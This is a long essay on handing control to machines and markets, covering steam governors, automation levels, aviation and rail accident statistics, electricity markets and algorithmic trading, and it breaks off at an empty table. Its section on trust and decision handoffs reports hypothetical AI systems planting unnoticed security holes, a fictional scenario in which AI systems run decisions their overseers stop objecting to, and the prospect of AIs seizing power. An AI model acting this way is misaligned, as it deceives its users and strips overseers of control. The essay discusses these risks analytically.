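# Handing control to machines and markets: whether it has paid off, and what that record says about advanced AI

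## What it means to give control to a technology, and how to count the benefit

Delegating control means letting a device, program or market make a class of decisions that people used to make, without a person approving each one. Governors began controlling the speed of steam engines in the late eighteenth century. Autopilots, telephone exchanges, grid controllers, stock-trading programs and software in tax and welfare offices followed, and AI models now write code for people who read little of it. Accident records, experiments and public inquiries provide much evidence on whether such transfers did more good than harm, and people on both sides of the debate about advanced AI cite it.

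*When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, as saying that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines." He listed power plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, traffic lights and, in some cases, nuclear retaliation, and said that AIs make over 85% of all stock trades. The article gives no source for that figure, and much of the list is not AI in today's sense (a traffic light can run on a timer). His reasoning is more convincing. He argues that these processes are too fast and involve too many variables for people to control them meaningfully, and that people accept this as long as the machines decide as they themselves would with enough intelligence, data and time. People would like to intervene only when the machines decide differently, but Yampolskiy says that identifying those cases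 is an unsolved problem.

The word "surrendered" is doubtful. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn also interviewed, found it hard to think of a decision by an AI system that no human had in some sense delegated to it. He gave the example of a walking robot, whose operator does not choose where each foot lands but has chosen to let the machine do so. Whether a transfer of control amounts to surrender depends on what control people kept, and above all on whether they kept an override, the power to stop or reverse what the automatic system is doing.

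### A governor and its feedback loop

Before James Watt fitted a governor to his steam engines in 1788, an attendant watched the engine and opened or closed the steam valve by hand. The governor does the same job with two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins around a vertical spindle. The faster the engine runs, the further out and up the balls swing, so their position indicates the speed. A linkage joins the arms to the steam valve. When the engine runs above its intended speed, the balls rise and the linkage closes the valve a little. The engine then gets less steam and slows, so the balls sink and the valve opens again. Engineers call this a feedback controller. It repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and makes an adjustment that shrinks the gap.

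In a made-up example, an engine has a target of 60 revolutions a minute, and its governor holds the valve half open at that speed and closes it by 5 percentage points for each extra revolution a minute. When the mill disconnects some of its looms, the engine needs the valve only 30% open to keep a steady speed. It speeds up until the governor has closed the valve that far, at 64 revolutions a minute, and stays there. So a plain governor keeps the speed near the target but not exactly on it. It can also make the speed less steady. If the linkage moves the valve sharply and the engine responds late, each correction arrives after the need for it has passed, and the speed swings up and down. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out the conditions under which such swings die away.

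The governor took over setting the steam valve, a decision that comes up every few seconds. The mill owner still chose the speed, and the attendant could still shut off the steam. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes early machines as working under direct human command through valves and switches, and dates feedback loops to the cybernetics of the mid-twentieth century. The governor does not fit that chronology, since it moved the valve by itself some 160 years earlier. The paper's account of the latest stage, in which systems derive their decisions from data, is more convincing. An observer can see from Watt's linkage why the valve closed, but in these newer systems nobody wrote the rule that connects measurement to action, and often nobody can read it.

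### Markets, and the programs that trade in them

A market determines how much is sold and at what price, though no person or device in it sets out to do so. Suppose that at $4 a crate the buyers in a fish market want 80 crates and the sellers offer 50. Some buyers would go short, so they bid more. As the price rises, a few buyers drop out and a few sellers bring more fish. At $5 the buyers want 65 crates and the sellers offer 65, and nobody has a reason to change plans. The shortage works like the error in speed in a governor, because it pushes the price up, which shrinks the shortage.

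The likeness stops at the target, because a mill owner picks 60 revolutions a minute but nobody picked $5 or 65 crates. This appeals to people who agree with the economist Friedrich Hayek that prices draw on knowledge no central office could collect. It is also a limitation, because a hungry person who cannot pay $5 has no influence on the result. An official who used to hand out fishing permits and now auctions them has delegated the choice of who fishes to a process based on what bidders pay.

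People still make every small decision in such a market unless they use trading programs. The market is the set of rules by which offers meet and prices form, and it can run well with only human brokers. A trading program is a participant that decides whether to buy or sell, as a human trader did before. Yampolskiy's 85% concerns the programs. Because the market and the programs are different things, a study that finds prices doing better than officials provides little evidence about whether programs trade better than people, and a crash that trading programs cause is weak evidence against prices.

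### Degrees of delegation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, with a computer doing varying amounts of the work. Their review produced a list of levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, the list was a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics then complained that the list gave designers no guidance, though it was never meant to. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a ten-level version in 2000, and MITRE, an American research organisation, reprints it in a paper on the lessons of aviation. The table paraphrases that version and adds an everyday example to each level.

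| Level | What the computer does | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | Finding the way from memory |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | A timetable app that shows every train |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A navigation app that shows three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | A keyboard that proposes the next word |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A phone that installs an update after a tap |
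| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | A laptop that restarts in 60 seconds unless someone cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A bank's fraud filter that blocks a card and texts its owner |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | A spam filter with a folder the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | An engine controller that lights a warning lamp for some faults |
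| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | An airbag |

Up to level 5, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. Delegation of control begins at level 6, where the machine acts unless a person objects. From that level on, people who watch the machine and step in when needed exercise supervisory control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

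Levels 7 to 9 on the list differ only in what the person is told afterwards. None of them specifies whether the person can undo the action, as someone with a spam filter can by moving a message back to the inbox, and that usually matters more. A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar, for example, gathers information with hardly any human help but leaves the choice of action entirely to the air traffic controller.

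### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Another weakness of the levels is that they describe the formal arrangement, and a person who can refuse may never do so. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a draft from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, offers two terms that don't depend on the formal arrangement. In a trust handoff, AI systems could do grave harm if they chose to, so people depend on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person formally approves them.

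Trust handoffs and decision handoffs can both be small. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of a program has made a small trust handoff, because the model could plant security holes that the programmer would not notice. A programmer who states a goal and then presses a key to accept whatever the model proposes has made a small decision handoff, though formally this is level 5. Kokotajlo's examples of large handoffs come from *AI 2027*, the group's own fictional scenario. Thousands of copies of one AI system in the scenario help to secure the network they run on while they design their successor. In one ending, AI systems later negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the human committee overseeing them doesn't object because its earlier objections only wasted time.

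Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king's reliance on a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind. This gives a workable test: a decision has been handed off if knowing what the people want no longer helps to predict the outcome.

One handoff can happen without the other. A board might have a chief executive who would never lie to it and would leave when dismissed, but still not want that person to run the organisation because they disagree about how much risk to take. AI systems could likewise be trustworthy but have the wrong aims for the job. Kokotajlo finds the reverse case harder to imagine, in which AI systems make all the important decisions but are guarded so closely that they could not seize power if they tried.

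A commenter under the post found both terms vague, pointing out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says its shareholders have handed off trust. The objection has some force against treating a handoff as an event with a date. But Kokotajlo already grants that both handoffs are matters of degree, and that people treat them as yes-or-no only for ease of communication.

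Older technologies fit one of the two terms better than the other. A mill owner who let a governor control the steam valve, and never looked at it, had made something close to a small decision handoff. But the governor made no choices and could fail only by breaking, so nobody depended on its choosing to behave. Greene's worry in Conn's article is about machines that do have choices. An employer who tells an employee to go and solve a problem relies on many unstated assumptions, such as that murder is out of bounds. With a machine that behaves in an equally open-ended way, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

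### Counting the net benefit

Kokotajlo's rule is to hand over control when the gains outweigh the losses, so applying it requires counting both. Net benefit here means gains minus losses, including losses from rare disasters, compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if people had kept the decision.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis in NASA's archive, supplies a test for one narrow job, noticing that something has broken. It needs the chance that a failure is present, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures or raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. Whichever has the better expected result should do the job. A sum for delegation on a larger scale can lump misses and false alarms together as errors, but it has to add running costs and the possibility of a common failure, one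 fault that makes many copies or parts of a system fail together. Delegation then pays, in an average year, if

n·c·(p_h − p_m) + S − K > q·D

Here n is the number of decisions a year, c is the cost of an error, and p_h and p_m are the error rates of people and of the machine. S is the value of the time saved, and K is the cost of running the system. On the right, q is the yearly chance of a common failure, and D is the damage it does.

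Suppose a hypothetical organisation makes a million decisions a year, and each error costs $1,000. People get 1% of the decisions wrong, so their 10,000 errors cost $10 million. The machine gets 0.4% wrong, so its 4,000 errors cost $4 million. If S and K are equal, they cancel, and the machine saves $6 million a year in ordinary errors. Suppose also that a common failure would do $200 million of damage. One such failure every 50 years would cost an average of $4 million a year, leaving a net saving of $2 million a year. One every 25 years would cost $8 million a year, for a net loss of $2 million a year. Delegation breaks even at one failure about every 33 years.

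In both cases the machine makes fewer than half as many everyday errors as people do. The answer depends on q, which is the hardest number to measure because even a couple of decades without a disaster would be unsurprising at either rate. If the organisation doubles its decisions and runs them all on the same software, its yearly saving doubles, but the damage from a shared fault may well double too.

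The value of p_m should be the error rate of the machine and its supervisors together, which may be lower or higher than the machine's own. People also fail together, as in a bank run or when everyone follows a manual that contains a mistake, so q·D should include only the damage beyond what such failures would have caused anyway. Finally, averaging makes a loss of $200 million once in 50 years equal to a loss of $4 million every year, but a firm with $100 million in reserves would survive only the second.

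The sum leaves out some things, including who gains and who loses. A bank may collect the $6 million while its customers bear most of the damage from a common failure, and the total is the same as if the bank had borne all of it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher whom Conn interviewed, added that without human control it can be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, which makes it harder for the losers to recover anything.

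The sum also omits lost skill, which can make the benefit of delegation look larger than it is. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, who commonly remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The hardest cases then go to someone with little recent practice. Suppose that after ten years of delegation people would get 2% of the decisions wrong instead of 1%. Using the new error rate would raise the calculated yearly saving from $6 million to $16 million, even though the machine is no better and the whole increase comes from people's loss of skill.

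The calculation also covers one year at a time, which assumes that people could take back control after any year in which delegation went badly. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on what might happen if AI systems took over major decisions, suggests that the systems might hand some of those decisions back, and concludes that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. A commenter replied that an institution can continue to exist but lose the competence to do its work. The commenter argued that people judge difficult work well because they have done similar work themselves, and that nothing exposes the loss of competence while the AI systems perform well. With common failures every 25 years, the organisation in the example loses an average of $2 million a year. If it still has people who can make the decisions, it can stop delegating after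 the first disaster. Otherwise it must either keep delegating and bear the losses, or stop and accept the error rate of people who have forgotten how to make the decisions.

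## Long-run accident records in aviation and railways

Airlines and railways have counted fatal accidents for more than half a century. Over that time, pilots and train drivers have handed a growing share of their work to machines, and accidents have become far rarer. The machines' contribution to this decline is harder to determine because nearly everything else about flying and running trains also changed.

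### What pilots handed over

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands off the controls while his mechanic walked out along a wing. A gyroscopic stabiliser kept the aircraft level. A spinning gyroscope keeps its direction when the aircraft tilts, so the stabiliser could use the angle between them to measure the tilt and move the control surfaces until the wings were level again. It was a feedback controller, like Watt's governor, and the pilot still chose where to go.

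Automatic landing took over a harder task. In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident flying from Paris to Heathrow, where fog often stopped flights, made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. This was supervisory control, because the equipment raised the nose for touchdown while the crew monitored it, ready to take over.

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, went further in one respect, because its computers can override a pilot's command. On older airliners, a pilot who pulls back hard enough can tilt the wings so steeply into the oncoming air that they lose lift, which is called a stall. The A320 is fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. When the pilot pulls the stick back, the computers normally produce a corresponding upward acceleration until the wings reach the steepest safe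 angle to the air, then hold that angle however far the pilot pulls. They also limit the bank (to 67 degrees), the pitch of the nose, the speed and the load on the structure. Engineers call the safe range of these quantities the flight envelope, and they call the computers' limits envelope protection.

The pilot can fly as before within the flight envelope, but the computers limit what the pilot can do at its edge, and the crew has no ordinary way to override them. On Boeing's 777, by contrast, a pilot can push through the limits with extra force. The protection also depends on sensors, and when these disagree, the computers drop some of the limits and leave more of the flying to the crew, as they did on Air France 447 before it crashed in 2009.

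### Accident rates since the first jets

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The rates in the table are ten-year averages. For the first two generations, they are the last values before the aircraft became too rare to count.

| Generation | In service from | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights |
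| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, computer navigation, terrain warning | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

The comparison between generations 3 and 4 is the most useful because both rates cover the same decade, but the two generations are used for different kinds of flying. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted for 2025 involved generation 3 jets, though envelope protection has little to do with any of them. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter, a 747 freighter veered off a runway and hit a vehicle, and an MD-11 freighter lost an engine at takeoff. The two freighters were 32 and 34 years old, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane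 Accidents* (2026).

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, as its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Its count omits the year's worst crash, that of an Air India Boeing 787, a generation 4 jet, which killed 260 people in June. Airbus and Boeing both left it out because investigators had not yet established the cause. With about 21 million generation 4 flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years, a rate of 0.04 means fewer than ten accidents in a decade, so one more would raise it noticeably. The airline association IATA included the crash in its 2025 total of 394 deaths in 8 fatal accidents (New Mobility News, *IATA Safety Report 2025*, 2026).

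Boeing's figures by aircraft type make the contribution of envelope protection look smaller. The 737-100 and -200 had 0.87 fatal hull losses (accidents that killed someone on board and wrote off the aircraft) per million departures over their whole service life. The rate was 0.27 for the 737-300 to -500 and about 0.08 for the 737-600 to -900. That is a fall of about 90%, though none of these models has fly-by-wire envelope protection. The original A320 family, which has it, has a rate of about 0.07. The comparison with the 737-600 to -900 slightly disadvantages the A320, whose record began about ten years earlier, when flying was riskier. Even so, most of the improvement since the early jets seems to have occurred in aircraft both with and without the protection.

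An individual passenger's risk of dying fell just as far. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated this risk per boarding in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). The table combines the figures from their work that Fortune (2025) and ScienceAlert reported.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
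| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Passengers were about 39 times safer at the end of the series than at the start. Barnett told MIT News that the risk had roughly halved every decade, which he compared to Moore's law. The decline was so steady that it is hard to credit any one device. There is no obvious break in the series after the A320 arrived in 1988, and the risk had already halved between the first two periods, before most of today's cockpit electronics existed.

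Many other things improved in those years. Jet engines failed less often, weather radar and better forecasts kept aircraft out of storms, and from the 1980s airlines trained crews to challenge a captain's mistakes. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture alongside technology.

### Comparing accidents a device can and cannot prevent

A before-and-after comparison becomes much more informative if it includes a second type of accident, one that the device could not have prevented. Better training or newer engines should make both types rarer, while the device should affect only its own target. Suppose that T is the rate of the targeted accidents after the change divided by their rate before, and U is the same ratio for the untargeted ones. The device's effect is then roughly

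1 − T/U

If both types fell by half, T/U is 1 and the estimated effect is zero. The method assumes that the two types would have fallen in the same proportion without the device, which nobody can observe directly.

Envelope protection should prevent loss of control in flight, but it can do little to stop an aircraft running off a runway. Airbus finds that since 1958 the fatal accident rate in generation 4 has been 91% lower than in generation 3 for loss of control, and 60% lower for running off the runway. T is therefore 0.09 and U is 0.40, which puts the effect (1 − T/U) at about 77%. Of every 100 loss-of-control accidents expected at the generation 3 rate, general improvements would have prevented about 60, and something specific to loss of control prevented another 31. Airbus credits some of the runway improvement to better management of the aircraft's speed and height on landing. If that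 is right, the 60% overstates the general improvement, and the true effect of envelope protection is larger.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. No generation 4 jet had a fatal loss-of-control accident from 2016 to 2025, in well over 100 million flights. At the generation 3 rate of 0.06 per million, 100 million flights would have produced six. (The window does leave out Air France 447.)

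Terrain warning has an even better record. In the 1970s airliners began to carry a device that measured their height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if that height shrank too fast, so it gave little notice of a steep mountainside ahead. The later terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map, so it can warn of mountains farther ahead. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Over the past 20 years the share of flights with this system and computer navigation grew from 68% to 99%, and the fatal rate for such crashes fell by 94%. Measured against the 72% fall for loss of control, that is a reduction of about 79%. Loss of control is a poor comparison, though, because envelope protection was spreading at the same time. Runway accidents are a better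 comparison, and Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, a consultancy's summary of the figures up to 2013, describes them as continuing more or less unabated while crashes into terrain fell dramatically.

But a terrain warning only advises pilots to pull up. They decide whether to do so and move the controls themselves, which puts the warning at level 4 on the ten-level list of automation. One of the strongest results in the airline record therefore supports using machines to advise people, but it is little evidence for or against handing them control.

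The comparison can also miss accidents that a device causes. Boeing lists one fatal accident for eastern and southern African airlines in the past decade, the 737 MAX crash that killed 157 people in 2019, and classifies it under system failures. A count of loss-of-control accidents would omit it, although an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airbus places the MAX in generation 3, so the crash counts against the less automated generation in its figures. A full account of a device has to subtract the accidents it caused, in any category, from those it prevented.

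### Automatic recovery on the F-16

Warnings cannot always stop fighter pilots from flying into the ground, because a hard turn can drain the blood from a pilot's head and leave the pilot unconscious. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16 since late 2014, acts without waiting for the pilot. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether a crash is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, describes how the system saved a student who blacked out in a high-speed manoeuvre and regained consciousness as the aircraft recovered.

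Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), its designers made it wait until after a human pilot would act, so that it would not interrupt low flying. The paper credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The late trigger makes those numbers more believable, since a pilot who was going to pull up unaided would usually have done so before the system acted.

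Before the system existed, the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes into terrain from 1992 to 2004, or 2.6 a year, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Those crashes killed 24 people. The twelve claimed saves in about nine years come to 1.3 a year, and only part of the fleet carried the system, so the number claimed is not implausibly high.

Mid-air collisions can serve as a comparison because the F-16 had no automatic protection against them. The Air Force had lost about one F-16 a year to these collisions on average, but when the Air Force Research Laboratory described the record in about 2021, there had been none since 2016. At the old rate, five years without a collision would happen less than 1% of the time, so something other than Auto GCAS had probably made F-16 flying safer too. If we simply compared the number of terrain crashes before and after 2014, we would credit Auto GCAS with some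 of that improvement.

The individual saves don't have this problem, because investigators can examine the flight path and assess whether the aircraft would have hit the ground. This still requires judgement. For the F-22, another fighter with a version of the software, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

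Auto GCAS looks worthwhile by almost any of these measures. DefenceTalk published a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save 14 F-16s, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of the fleet. It has already saved more people than forecast, and nearly as many aircraft. The danger is a false activation, but Air Combat Command says that test pilots recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The delegation is also very narrow, because the machine takes over for only a few seconds, when the likely alternative is a crash.

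### Brakes for trains that pass a red signal

In train protection, too, the driver controls the train and the system brakes it if it breaks a limit. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) uses radio transmitters between the rails that switch on when the signal is red. One pair, at the signal, triggers the brakes of any train that passes over it. Another pair, some distance before the signal, measures a train's speed by the time it takes to travel from one transmitter to the other, and triggers the brakes if the train is approaching too fast. TPWS is designed to stop the train before the point where it could hit another, though not always before the signal. Full automatic train protection goes further, with an on-board computer that continuously calculates how fast the train can go and still stop in time.

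Four fatal accidents between 1989 and 1999 in which trains passed stop signals led Britain to adopt the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). By 2003 it was on all trains and more than 12,000 signals, according to APM's *The Train Protection and Warning System*. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) provides the data to test the effect of TPWS. It lists 81 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns from 1967 to 2019 and records whether automatic train protection could have prevented each one.

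Evans's counts are consistent with TPWS working very well, but also with it adding little to improvements already under way. No accident of the preventable kind has occurred since 2001, but the numbers are small. There were four preventable accidents and five others in the ten years up to 2001, and only two others from 2002 to 2019. If preventable accidents had fallen in the same proportion as the others, 1.6 would have been expected in the later period, with about a one in five chance of seeing none. Preventable accidents had also fallen from nine in 1967–1971 to two in 1997–2001, before TPWS was widespread.

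Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give clearer evidence. The estimated risk from trains passing red signals fell by around 80% from March 2001 to September 2006, as TPWS came into use. However, Rail Engineer credits TPWS "together with other industry improvements" and does not separate the two. The timing and the way TPWS brakes trains make it reasonable to give it a large part of the credit, but these figures don't show how large.

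Evans also reports that fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles at level crossings rose from 16 in 1977–1981 to 30 in 1982–1986. He suggests that the rise may have resulted from replacing staffed crossings with certain types of automatic ones. From 1967 to 2019, fatal collisions with road vehicles per train-kilometre fell by an average of 3.8% a year, compared with 7.4% for other fatal train accidents.

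Accounts of Evans's work disagree about whether the mix of causes of rail accidents has changed in Europe as a whole. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) says that trains passing stop signals caused 40% of the accidents in 1990–1999 and 21% in 2010–2019, and that Evans attributes the change to train protection. A summary by PACTS, a British transport safety council, says the mix did not change and calls the improvement "across the board". An earlier table by Evans, in *The economics of railway safety* (2013), supports ETSC's account. It lists passed signals as the cause of 35 of the 86 accidents with a known cause in the 1990s (41%) and 26 of 81 in 2000–2010 (32%).

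In the ETSC figures, accidents per kilometre fell by about 6% a year overall. Over two decades, those caused by passed signals fell by roughly 85% and the rest by about 62%, so the formula gives train protection an effect of about 60%. But the cause was unknown for 40 of the 126 accidents in the 1990s, far more than in later years, so the share attributed to passed signals in that decade could be far off. The series also ends before the head-on collision in northern Greece in February 2023.

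### The price of preventing rare accidents

Evans calls automatic train protection the best-documented example of railways adopting measures whose safety benefits are worth much less than they cost. Britain's safety regulator valued each prevented death at £2.65 million in its assessment of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). The actual cost per life saved could be much higher. Four preventable accidents in ten years, with an average of about four deaths each, come to 1.6 deaths a year, so preventing them all would have been worth about £4 million a year. The real toll was higher because the Ladbroke Grove collision of 1999 alone killed 31 people, but even with those deaths included, the value rises to only about £10 million a year, excluding injuries and damage. That benefit required equipment on every train and at thousands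 of signals.

Railtrack, the company that then owned the British rail network, made a similar calculation when it chose TPWS in 1999. It expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by trains passing signals at danger, at around a fifth of the cost of full train protection.

The United States chose an expensive kind of automatic train protection. After a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008, Congress required Positive Train Control, which compares a train's position and speed with its permitted limits and brakes the train if the driver does not. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about twenty times what its safety benefits were worth, because there were few deaths it could prevent. By Evans's figures for 2000–2009, train collisions and derailments caused about 13 of the roughly 875 accidental deaths on American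 railways each year. Most of the other people killed were trespassers or people at level crossings, whom the system does little to protect. Railways finished installing it only at the end of 2020, and with so few deaths to prevent, several good years would be weak evidence that it works.

Train drivers' error rate, p_h in the net-benefit sum, was already so low that even a perfect machine could save little, while the running cost K stayed high. Auto GCAS had a high net benefit because F-16 pilots crashed often and their aircraft were expensive. A device that works as intended can still be a poor use of money if the same money would save more lives at level crossings.

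### Crews who are still on board

Accident records also leave out accidents that were avoided because a machine alerted the crew or the crew corrected a machine. Boeing's list of 36 accidents for 2025 includes two in which people were seriously injured while their aircraft was responding to a collision alarm, which tells pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft. The list does not include collisions that such alarms prevented, or flights on which a pilot noticed a faulty autopilot, switched it off and landed normally.

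The airline figures measure crews and machines together, so nobody can work out from them how often the machines would have crashed alone. They also don't show how today's pilots would manage without the machines, since some have probably lost manual skill. An airline that wanted to fly without pilots could not use the rate of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights as evidence that this would be safe. To show with 95% confidence that pilotless airliners were at least that safe, using accident counts alone, it would need about 75 million flights without a fatal accident. At the 2025 rate, the world's generation 4 fleet would take more than three years to fly that many.

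## Natural experiments in markets, power dispatch and telephone exchanges

Airlines and railways changed so many things at once that their accident records leave it uncertain what would have happened if they hadn't handed over control. Other handovers took place in one stock, region or city months or years before the next, so economists can compare the early cases with the late ones. Some of these comparisons also bear on an old argument about whether prices make better use of knowledge than planners do.

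### What prices do, and whether a computer could do it

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a planner's main problem is getting the necessary knowledge, not doing the calculations. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these details, but the details are lost when a central office combines them into statistics.

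In Hayek's example, a mine closes and tin becomes more expensive. A company that makes cans then uses less tin, and so do thousands of others, though hardly any of them know about the mine. They would do the same if someone had found a profitable new use for tin, and they don't need to know which happened. Hayek called the price system "a kind of machinery for registering change" and compared its users to an engineer watching a few dials. He also quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's claim that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them.

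The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange (1967) wrote that he would now give the equations to a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He considered the market a slow, pre-electronic computer. Its prices can swing back and forth, as an engine's speed does when its governor responds too late, and each swing makes some people richer and others poorer. But he accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer of his time, and that shops should keep selling consumer goods at market prices.

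Faster computers weaken Lange's concession about complexity but don't resolve Hayek's objection. Someone still has to enter the costs before a computer can solve the equations, and a factory manager who expects a tougher target after reporting low costs has a reason to overstate them. In a competitive market, a seller who overstates costs loses business.

### Letting a market choose which power plants run

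Electricity markets combine the two approaches. Demand for power changes all day, and grid operators match it by turning plants up and down, which engineers call dispatch. For most of the twentieth century, American utilities dispatched the plants in their own areas and arranged trades with their neighbours one at a time. Between 1999 and 2012 many areas switched to a market. Plant owners there use their local knowledge to submit offers stating how much power they will produce and at what price, and a computer picks the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry.

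In a made-up example, utility A needs 100 megawatts and has a 150-megawatt plant that produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour. Utility B also needs 100 megawatts and has two 60-megawatt plants, one producing power for $25 per megawatt-hour and the other for $60. If each utility serves only its own customers, together they spend $5,900 an hour. In a joint market, the computer runs A's plant at full power and gets the other 50 megawatts from B's cheaper plant. This costs $4,250 an hour, a saving of $1,650.

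Whether the market saves money in practice depends on how the plants' owners behave. Such markets usually pay every plant the price of the most expensive offer they accept, which here is $25. If one company owned both of the cheap plants, it could pretend that the $25 plant had broken down. The $60 plant would then set the price, and the company would earn $40 on each megawatt-hour from its $20 plant instead of $5. Production would cost $6,000 an hour, more than before the market existed.

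The ideal test would use a lottery to decide which areas got a market. In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control do something similar, and some places get the change earlier than others for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. The simplest estimate is

effect = (change where the decision moved) − (change where it did not)

Places without the change serve as the comparison group, as untargeted accidents did for safety devices. If costs fell by $4 per megawatt-hour in areas that adopted the market and by $1 elsewhere, the estimated saving is $3. The method misses any effect that reaches both groups equally.

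Steve Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, applied this method to hourly data on demand and on power plants' costs and output. He found that markets cut production costs by about 5%. The areas traded about 25% more electricity with each other, and the savings from that trade rose by 55%. The cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%. These gains came from using existing plants better, as Hayek's argument would predict.

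Cicala's estimate covers the cost of producing electricity, not the prices customers paid. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal (2021), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, found that prices rose after deregulation despite modest cost savings, because companies raised their markups. Cicala's estimate also leaves out pollution, investment in new plants and the damage from rare blackouts. The operators whom the market replaced already used computers to plan their own areas, so the study compares two ways of organising people and computers, not people with a machine.

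### Automatic quotes on the New York Stock Exchange

Trading programs are a different kind of delegation, because they replace only some of the participants and leave the market in place. At the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist ran trading in each stock. Until 2003, clerks typed in each stock's quote, the best prices at which anyone was offering to buy or sell, and they barely kept up. Then the exchange introduced autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the orders changed. The exchange started with six stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on 27 May.

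Autoquote gave trading programs current prices much sooner, but did not itself trade. In *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used autoquote's staggered introduction to estimate how the programs affected trading costs. They could not see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages relative to trading volume, since programs place and cancel orders much more often than people do. The paper's 2007 draft reported that message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50% as autoquote was introduced.

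Their main measure of cost was the effective half-spread, the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the quote. Suppose that the midpoint is $50.00 and an investor pays $50.02. The half-spread is 2 cents, or 4 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If the midpoint is $50.015 five minutes later, the seller has lost 3 of those basis points because the price moved, and has kept only 1. In general, for a purchase at price p,

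(p − m)/m = (p − m₅)/m + (m₅ − m)/m

where m is the midpoint at the time of the trade and m₅ is the midpoint five minutes later. The first term on the right is what the seller keeps. The other is what the seller loses to price movements, often because the buyer knew something the seller did not.

The table gives estimates from the 2008 slides by Hendershott and colleagues. Each number is the change in basis points when trading volume per message falls by $100, a sign of more algorithmic trading.

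| | Largest fifth of companies | Second fifth | Middle fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
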